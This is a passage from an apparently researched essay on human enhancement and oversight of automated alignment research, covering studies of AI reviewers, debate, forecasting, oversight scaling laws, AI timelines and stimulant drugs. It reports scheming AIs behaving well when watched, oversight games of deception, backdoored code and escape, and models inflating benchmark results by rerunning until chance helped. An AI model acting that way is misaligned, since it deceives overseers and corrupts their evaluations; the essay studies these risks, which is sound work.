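**Unfamiliar mistakes.** Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would not, so reviewers do not look for them. Bowkis and his colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see what the test is for. Models can also sometimes recognise who wrote a text, so information could leak in ways no reviewer would think to check.

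Evidence from a related job, reviewing scientific papers, suggests that AI systems make different mistakes from people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that people and AI systems had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a measure that combined correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the scientists also identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that the human reviewers did not share. The AI reviewers often misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material across long documents, or treated minor issues as serious.

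The first reviewer to catch a mistake of this sort needs broad knowledge and enough attention to notice that something ordinary is wrong. Other reviewers can then learn to look for it. A modest improvement in attention could be enough, and so could a good catalogue of known AI mistakes. Frequent use of AI alone is apparently not enough, because frequent users of agents in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were no better at fixing defects than other participants.

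Agents that share training data and a training process are likely to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with only 3% for two human reviewers. Using different AI systems helps somewhat. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 of the errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms. The study also did not test human reviewers, so it does not show that people would have noticed what was missing.

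To see that ten papers depend on one assumption, a person must keep a lot of research in mind and have the insight to recognise the assumption. A better memory would help them keep track of the research, but so would software. UK AISI suggests borrowing a safety-engineering method that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another in a network diagram. Recognising an assumption that everyone in the field shares is harder, and probably takes a large gain in insight or a person with a different background. The 3% figure from Kim and colleagues is a reason to recruit more varied reviewers as well as abler ones.

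Agents can write far more than people can read. More papers contain more errors in total and pressure reviewers to hurry. Someone who reads 20% faster can check 20% more, which is not enough to keep up if the agents' output doubles. Sustained attention may be more valuable. *Looks Fine to Me* reports that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent fixing the defects, so the difference does not prove that slower checking would have caught more.

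The same experiment suggests how quickly vigilance fades. When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct piece of work came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the pattern fits the broader argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing automation wears down the abilities that oversight requires. An overseer who only watches gets tired, becomes complacent and loses practice, and so is least prepared for the rare events that matter most. Even a small gain in sustained attention would be useful if it lasted through a working day. Better working arrangements, with breaks and occasional planted errors, might achieve the same gain.

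**Arguments people cannot follow.** The solution to aligning a superintelligence might depend on concepts that no human has, or on patterns that an AI has learned from huge amounts of data. To evaluate such a solution, a reviewer would need insight of a kind that present experts lack, not just more time, attention or memory. Only strong enhancement could help, and it might help only for a while, because the AI agents would keep improving.

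Cognitive ability is only part of what an overseer needs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists expertise and an accurate understanding of the situation, but also the authority and willingness to intervene, and coordination with other overseers. A company could employ very able reviewers and ignore them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also distinguishes the capacity for oversight from its use. It defines the oversight gap as the amount of oversight that AI research needs minus the amount it gets. Expertise, staff and monitoring tools add to an organisation's capacity, and enhancement can increase only that capacity, which the organisation may still leave unused to save money or through negligence.

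### Carlsmith's case for automating anyway

Carlsmith takes these problems seriously but still thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He begins by distinguishing two ways of evaluating work. A reader can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by studying the physics in it, which he calls output-focused evaluation, or by looking into who wrote it and how, which he calls process-focused evaluation. Most real judgements mix the two. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI, so people have to examine its output more carefully or find new ways to study the process.

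Researchers can study the process by examining how an AI behaves on problems that people can check, and working out how that behaviour carries over to problems they cannot. They can also look inside the model for signs of its goals. Both are largely experimental work, which Carlsmith expects to be the easiest kind to automate. Agents could also test oversight methods that nobody has thought of yet. He therefore hopes that automated experiments will make conceptual research easier to check.

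Carlsmith also sets a lower bar than critics sometimes assume. The agents would need to match the best human experts, so people would be reviewing work at the level of their ablest colleagues, not that of a superintelligence. People could let the research run and step in only when they saw a problem. Companies that want AI to do biology or design products face many of the same difficulties in judging its work, so they have a commercial reason to solve them. Carlsmith concedes that the solutions might come too late for alignment, and that mistakes in those fields may do less harm.

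Scheming would make all this harder, because a scheming AI could behave well whenever it thought people were studying it. Carlsmith describes three ways to proceed. Developers could use AIs that lack the long-term goals scheming requires. They could detect scheming and train it away. As a last resort, they could use work from AIs that might be scheming, but only work they could check thoroughly, and stop once they had a better option.

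UK AISI's strongest reply is about moving from problems people can check to problems they cannot. An AI's success on a checkable task is informative only if it behaves the same way on the task that matters, and nobody can confirm that without being able to judge its work on that task. Bowkis and colleagues think a detailed theory of how training generalises might solve this problem, but no such theory exists yet. Carlsmith accepts that someone must combine the evidence into a judgement about risk, and that this is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that it will not require much new conceptual research for human-level agents.

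If he is right, today's experts could supervise the first automated researchers, and enhancement would mainly make their checking more reliable. But he acknowledges that alignment researchers disagree about which existing research is good, so an agent that matched the top experts would satisfy only some of them. Abler judges might settle more of these disagreements, though philosophers are very able and have not settled their own disagreements.

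### Does help from AI make people better checkers?

Giving people an AI assistant, the obvious alternative to improving them, can raise their accuracy without making them better at catching the AI's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small model, on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI answered 68.9% correctly, and a majority vote of the participants 49.9%. A system that chose between the two according to their confidence scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points better than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly every time would have raised the score to only about 78%. The AI's confidence did little to identify those questions.

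Xu and colleagues then showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from accepting good suggestions. People gained 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right, but only 5.3 points where they were wrong, which could have been chance. Dividing questions into smaller parts raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but didn't raise it on any of the three tests of detecting deception, which are the closest of the group to checking an AI for scheming.

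Some teams of people and AI do better than either would alone. In the question-answering game described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people on their own answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly, and the best AI on each team would have answered about three quarters correctly. The teams answered 81.7% correctly. Only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both of the AI systems' answers. People helped mostly by recognising a good answer from an AI, but they sometimes gave up a correct answer of their own for an incorrect one.

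In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. This is meant to make the right answer easier to recognise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single AI, which might be arguing for either answer, had no significant effect. When several judges combined their decisions in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

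Debate therefore helped people overcome false beliefs, but their 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The improvement from voting suggests that sensibly combining the votes of more judges can achieve some of what an abler judge might. AI judges could not reliably replace people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance.

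Judges also have to do some checking themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debates in which one AI proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker AI judged. Criticism helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge verified the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairings where debate did not help, judges checked much less after a critic had responded. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique was nearly as useful and used less computation. If people behave like those judges, enhancement should target their readiness to verify persuasive claims, which depends on habit and patience at least as much as on intelligence.

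UK AISI suggests ways to improve human judgement directly, such as selecting and training judges carefully, designing better review software, and having experts deliberate in a structured way. It expects these measures to fall short because "human judgement is fundamentally limited". The argument for strong enhancement is that it could raise this limit. Bowkis and his colleagues look instead to better methods of oversight, though they note that breaking a problem into parts still leaves people with some fuzzy judgements to make. Existing methods also cannot recombine the parts well when the evidence is correlated.

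### Are people still better at judging probabilities?

An OSA is a kind of forecast, so forecasting contests offer some evidence about whether people still judge uncertain matters better than AI. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions whose answers are soon known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

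The best human forecasters may still have an edge over AI. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually in the summer of 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts leading models level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a different test, but that test's organisers last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

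Wilson's results also show how much the choice of judges matters. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, while the ten best bots were almost level with them. If human overseers vary as much, a company could gain a lot by choosing the best ones, which would take much less time than enhancing anyone.

Forecasting contests, however, test judgement under favourable conditions. The questions are clear and the answers arrive within months, so both people and bots can learn from their mistakes. A researcher who estimates the chance that an AI is scheming may never find out whether the estimate was good. People could still be better than AI at such estimates despite losing their lead at forecasting, perhaps because their errors differ from the AI's, but contest results cannot show that they are.

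### How fast does oversight fail as the gap widens?

The best numerical estimates of how oversight depends on ability come from experiments in which weaker AI models supervised stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

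p = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O) / 400))

Here O is the overseer's rating at the game, A is the rating of the AI it oversees, and p is the probability that the overseer wins. If the overseer is rated 1,000 and the AI 1,400, the difference is 400, so p is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. An extra 100 points for the overseer would raise p to 15%, and an extra 200 would raise it to 24%. If the AI were 800 points ahead, p would be 1%, and an extra 100 points would raise it to less than 2%. A small improvement in the overseer therefore raises p most when the gap is already fairly small.

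In Engels and colleagues' model, greater general ability raises a player's rating at a particular game only within a certain range. A player below that range gains nothing from a small improvement in ability, because the task is still beyond them, while a player above it has already mastered the game. Someone who lacks the background to evaluate an alignment argument at all may be below the range, and would then benefit little from weak enhancement.

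Engels and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate success when the AI was 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability, as measured by ratings based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
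| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Success rates fell further when the gap was wider. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, though, extra ability improved models more as overseers than as opponents. In Backdoor Code it helped the opponent more, mainly because abler models were better at writing working backdoors, not at disguising them. How much an abler overseer helps therefore depends heavily on the task, and developers could choose oversight methods in which the overseer's ability matters more.

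The estimates allow for a chain of intermediate overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger AI, much like UK AISI's chain of agents. A chain helps only when the task favours the overseer. If an overseer and an AI of equal general ability would be evenly matched, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps lowers this to 6%, because each step succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed. If the task instead gave the overseer a 400-point advantage against an AI of equal general ability, one step would succeed 50% of the time and two steps 58%.

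Engels and colleagues also note that risk accumulates when people must repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If oversight had a 10% chance of failing each time, and any failure were permanent, the chance of having avoided one would drop below half after seven generations. Halving the risk to 5% would extend that to fourteen. On these assumptions, even a modest improvement in overseers could delay failure considerably, if the AI's lead over them did not grow.

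All the overseers in these games were AI models from 2025 or earlier, and the deception was staged at the experimenters' request. Nobody knows how to convert differences in chatbot ratings into IQ points, so the formula cannot predict how much better an overseer with 1 SD more ability would do.

None of these studies of oversight tested enhanced people. They compared novices with experienced programmers, individuals with groups, and weaker AI models with stronger ones. The comparison between programmers comes closest to measuring the effect of human ability, but years of practice could explain most of the difference. UK AISI proposes experiments on problems that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, using the experts' verdicts to measure how much an oversight method helps the non-experts. Researchers could use the same problems to compare people with equal training but different scores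 on tests of reasoning or attention. That would show whether people with greater natural ability are better overseers, without waiting for enhancement.

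## How long might there be before transformative AI?

Enhancement can help with alignment only if it reaches researchers while their judgement still affects how AI develops. The time available depends on when transformative AI arrives, and well-informed people's estimates differ by more than a decade. They also forecast different events. Some forecast an AI that matches the best AI researchers, which may still be unable to do many other jobs. Others forecast "full automation", which is a higher bar than transformative AI because transformative AI only has to do most cognitive work.

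### Forecasts in late 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast in November 2026. Earlier in the year, he writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Two weeks later he hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenarios *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. The table gives Patel's new forecast, those from the discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), and one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, from *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

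| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
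| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | A couple of years away, possibly a couple of months |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

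These four people argue about AI in public and are not a representative sample of experts. Larger surveys have given later dates, but they become outdated quickly. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Almost all the evidence that now changes forecasters' minds came after the survey. Erdil's view has changed a lot since 2025, when he argued on Patel's podcast that artificial general intelligence was three decades away. Even with his slower forecast, he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

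Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. This is a feedback loop in which better AI makes better use of a fixed stock of computing power and data, which produces still better AI, so that perhaps ten years of progress happens in six months. Kokotajlo thinks this will probably happen once AI research is fully automated, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil thinks the existing evidence is too weak to justify much confidence that the loop would go that far before it stopped.

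Patel bases much of his case on mathematics. In 2024 the best models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In autumn 2026 one of OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is still very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to, because they want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. He says that much of the work of finding such methods consists of persistently trying ideas and connecting results from neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier.

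Patel's reply is more convincing about AI research than about alignment research. If AI improves fastest at problems with a clear test of success, transformative AI could arrive while the parts of alignment without such a test still depend on people. Short timelines would then make it more valuable to have people who can judge this work better, but leave less time to enhance their abilities.

### Is progress speeding up?

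The newest evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of how well its models do this. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of word fragments in a test text, p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, and Σ means summing over all the fragments. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The overfeed.news article *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically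 gave the correct next fragment a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

METR fitted two straight lines to these data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one.

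Nobody knows how long the new rate will last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. According to gw, the company fixed the problem around March 2026, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. Such a catch-up would end when the backlog ran out. The measurement may also be flawed. Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not account for that.

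Two broader capability indexes have not departed from their trends as OpenAI's loss has. In a note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), this might explain the discrepancy. METR offers it only as a hypothesis, but it is a reason not to treat a sevenfold acceleration in loss as a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do.

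There is good evidence of a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023. The best fit had separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

A forecast depends more on the cause of the speed-up than on its size, because only some causes would keep speeding things up. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research, which could compound. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training arrived and coding agents were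 still too weak to contribute much. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI-driven research were a second, separate boost, one might expect some company's rate of improvement to have doubled twice, but each company's doubled only once. METR had access to internal data and staff that nostalgebraist lacked, though its figure for AI's share of the acceleration was partly a guess.

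A company's overall pace of progress cannot settle the question by itself, because AI could contribute a good deal while other sources of progress became harder to find, leaving the pace unchanged.

Direct tests of AI research suggest that full automation is not imminent. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI describes people as still central. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether models can carry out a whole research project. According to Owen, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an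 adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the idea. InnovationEval counts somewhat against Patel's view, because he expects AI to excel at well-defined problems like improving a training score. But it covers only one technique, and Owen also calls recent progress exceptionally fast. The evidence fits a median forecast of a few years at least as well as one of a few months, and it does not rule out Erdil's estimate of 2040.

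### Lead time and the chance of arriving first

A route's lead time, L, is the sum of four delays:

- development, until the method works in people (or, for emulation, on a computer);
- trials and approval, until researchers can legally and safely use it;
- uptake, until suitable people have actually chosen it and received it;
- the time before the enhanced person or emulation does useful research.

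Suppose an implant needs three years of development and four of trials. If the first researchers then take six months to obtain it and another six months to learn to use it well, L is eight years. A drug already on the market skips most of the development and trial time. For a genetic change made to an embryo, the last delay is very long because the child has to grow up first.

A simple rule turns lead time into a chance of success. Let m be the median wait for transformative AI in years, and assume that the chance of its arrival, if it has not already come, is the same every year. The chance that it has still not arrived then halves every m years. After L years there have been L/m halvings, so

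chance that the route arrives first = 2^(−L/m)

The table shows this calculation for two values of m, one close to Patel's date of 2030 and the other close to Erdil's median of 2040. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts for any real method.

| Lead time | m = 4 years | m = 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 91% |
| 8 years | 25% | 67% |
| 20 years | 3% | 37% |

Someone who cannot choose between the two columns can average their probabilities. With equal weights, a route with a 20-year lead time has about a 20% chance of arriving before transformative AI, and nearly all of that chance comes from the slower forecast. Funding a slow route is therefore in effect a bet that transformative AI is far off or that somebody will delay it.

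Enhancement also has to arrive early enough to be useful, since a researcher enhanced a month before transformative AI would achieve very little. Replacing L with L + w gives the chance of having at least w years for useful work. With m = 4, a two-year route has a 71% chance of arriving before transformative AI but only a 42% chance of leaving at least three years for that work.

A constant yearly chance does not fit the forecasters' own numbers. Erdil's forecast puts more of the risk in the next few years. With m = 14, the rule gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2029, while he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion alone. If an explosion would quickly bring transformative AI, the chance that a two-year route finishes first is closer to 80% than to the table's 91%. His median may also be too late to use here, because it is for full automation, which demands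 more than transformative AI does.

The rule also overstates enhancement's chances on Patel's forecast, at least for slow routes. With m = 4, it gives a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2030 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2034. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, so he would presumably put both chances lower. Kokotajlo's forecast is even shorter. More than even odds before 2029 imply a median of about two years at most. With a two-year median, an eight-year route has roughly a 6% chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives, and a 20-year route has about a one in a thousand chance.

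Lead times are also uncertain, and they could shrink if AI speeds up medical research. This would mostly shorten the time needed to develop interventions, because trials would still have to wait for outcomes in their participants and children would still take as long to grow up.

### What a pause would change

A pause delays AI while work on enhancement continues. If a pause of P years begins now and holds completely, and the yearly chance of transformative AI then returns to its old level, a route that takes longer than the pause has a 2^(−(L − P)/m) chance of arriving first. A faster route is certain to arrive first. With m = 4, a five-year pause would raise an eight-year route's chance from 25% to 59%, but a 20-year route's only from 3% to 7%. Without a pause, a slowdown that halved the yearly chance would double m, giving the eight-year route a 50% chance and the 20-year route 18%.

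Real pauses would probably work less well than that. Some developers might cheat or refuse to join. AI companies might also keep buying chips and collecting ideas during the pause, then advance very quickly when it ended. If gw is right about OpenAI, the company's models made a similar jump in 2026 after two years of stalled pretraining. A pause that limited only large training runs would therefore delay transformative AI by less time than the pause lasted.

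Most current proposals are to pace AI, moving ahead only as safety methods allow. Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for shared safety standards in an essay on 30 November. They disclosed that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what they called a real competitive cost. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the essay names no outside body to verify compliance.

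Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports pacing but doubts that it can rely so heavily on loss. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures are not comparable. Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Companies that had reached a limit on loss could still make their models more capable through more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to do it. His post also discusses independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Without such checks, a limit on loss might hardly change m.

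Christiano would pause progress in frontier AI algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Mowshowitz summarises Christiano as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that if a good outcome will need a global treaty, the United States and its allies should stop antagonising China.

All of these proposals would hold AI back until some safety condition is met, which could take months or decades. If alignment turns out to be too hard for today's researchers and their AI assistants, an honestly enforced condition would keep the pause going for a long time, giving enhancement time to arrive when people most need it. But companies or governments under competitive pressure might relax the condition before enhancement arrives.

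The slower routes nearly require a pause. Under the rule, a route needs a pause of L − m years to have an even chance of being ready before transformative AI. With a 20-year lead time, the pause must last six years if m is 14, 16 years if m is 4, and 18 years if m is 2. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want the AI companies shut down first. Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage so long a pause, so he looks first to methods that could work without one.

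## Can drugs or brain stimulation make a healthy researcher think better?

Using drugs already on the market would not require a pause in AI development. A researcher could get a prescription and settle on a dose within about three months. Even if the median wait for transformative AI is only two years, the rule for lead times implies a 92% chance of doing so before it arrives. It is unclear whether these drugs make a healthy, rested person any better at research.

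### What the drugs do in the brain

People who take drugs to study or work better mostly use caffeine, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), amphetamine (the active ingredient of Adderall) or modafinil. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate and amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day.

Brain cells signal to one another by releasing chemicals, which molecular pumps called transporters then take back. Methylphenidate blocks the transporters for dopamine and, more weakly, those for noradrenaline, so both chemicals act for longer. Amphetamine does this too, and makes cells release more dopamine. Dopamine affects how rewarding a task feels and how much effort it seems worth, while noradrenaline raises alertness. Scientists understand modafinil less well. It weakly blocks the dopamine transporter, and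 a review, *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (2015), lists indirect effects on several other chemicals, including two that help keep people awake. Caffeine instead blocks the receptors for adenosine, which builds up during waking hours and makes people sleepy.

A person who feels alert and keen will respond faster and keep going for longer. But solving a hard problem also requires choosing a good approach and noticing when it is failing, and it isn't obvious how any of these drugs would help with that.

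Brain scans support the distinction. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) analysed scans of 5,795 American children, 337 of whom had taken a prescription stimulant that morning. Those 337 children's scans differed from the others mainly in regions involved in arousal and reward, and looked much like the scans of children who slept longer. Attention networks showed no significant difference, although the study had a 95% chance of detecting one. Five healthy adults scanned on and off methylphenidate showed the same main changes. Stimulants may therefore help people concentrate by making them more awake and more motivated, without improving attention itself.

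### Average effects in healthy adults

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed comparison of the prescription drugs in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* They combined 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep and had taken a single dose of a drug or a placebo. The table gives their effect sizes, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

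| Ability | Methylphenidate | Modafinil | Amphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling learned material | 0.43* | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | 0.42* | −0.13 | 1.08 |
| Holding back an automatic response | 0.27* | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Updating the contents of working memory | 0.06 | 0.28* | 0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | −0.14 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Switching between tasks | 0.02 | −0.02 | One study only |
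| Selective attention | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| Retrieving long-term knowledge | One study only | 0.15 | No studies |
| All tests together | 0.21* | 0.12* | 0.21 |

The table has no row for reasoning because Roberts and colleagues did not analyse it as a separate ability. Across the abilities they did analyse, methylphenidate had a small overall effect and modafinil had a smaller one. Amphetamine's average effect was the same as methylphenidate's, but it was not statistically significant because results varied so widely across the amphetamine trials. Roberts and colleagues suggest ruling out amphetamine as an enhancer, but its true effect is uncertain and may not be zero.

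The real averages may be lower than these. Twenty-two published papers lacked usable data, and many of them had found no effect. An earlier meta-analysis with 1,409 participants, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, found a medium-sized benefit for memory after a delay, but also signs that favourable results were more likely to be published. The paper suggests that healthy people may be taking stimulants more for energy and motivation than for cognition.

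Caffeine does not look weaker than the prescription drugs. *Acute caffeine intervention and cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis published in September 2026, combined 14 studies of people aged 20 or under and found an average effect size of 0.41. In regular coffee drinkers, part of such a gain might come from relief of withdrawal. The meta-analysis found no clear link between the size of the effect and people's usual caffeine intake, but it probably included too few studies to detect one.

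*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) compared three of the drugs on the same set of tests. The researchers randomly assigned 48 healthy men, 16 per drug, to 20 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of modafinil or 200 mg of caffeine. Each man took his drug on one day and a placebo on another, about a week apart, and began the tests 90 minutes after each dose. A day after learning a list of 72 words, men who had taken methylphenidate recalled an average of 20.7, compared with 14.1 after the placebo. They also felt less tired. Caffeine shortened reaction times on a test of sustained attention. Modafinil had no significant effect on any test after correction for multiple comparisons.

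Their trial did include a reasoning test, in which the men completed patterns of geometric figures. They got 74% of their answers right with methylphenidate and 68% with the placebo. The difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation, could easily be chance in a group of 16. The trial therefore provides no good evidence that methylphenidate improves reasoning, but it was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

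### More effort, worse work

Most of these tests are short and simple, but *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used the knapsack problem, which demands systematic thought. A person sees a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and must choose the most valuable combination that a bag can hold.

The natural strategy of starting with the items worth most per kilogram can fail. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg, and the choice is between a 6 kg item worth $66 and two 5 kg items worth $50 each. The 6 kg item is worth more per kilogram, but it leaves no room for the others, so the bag contains $66 of goods instead of the $100 that the two lighter items are worth together. With a dozen items there are thousands of combinations, and trying them at random takes far too long.

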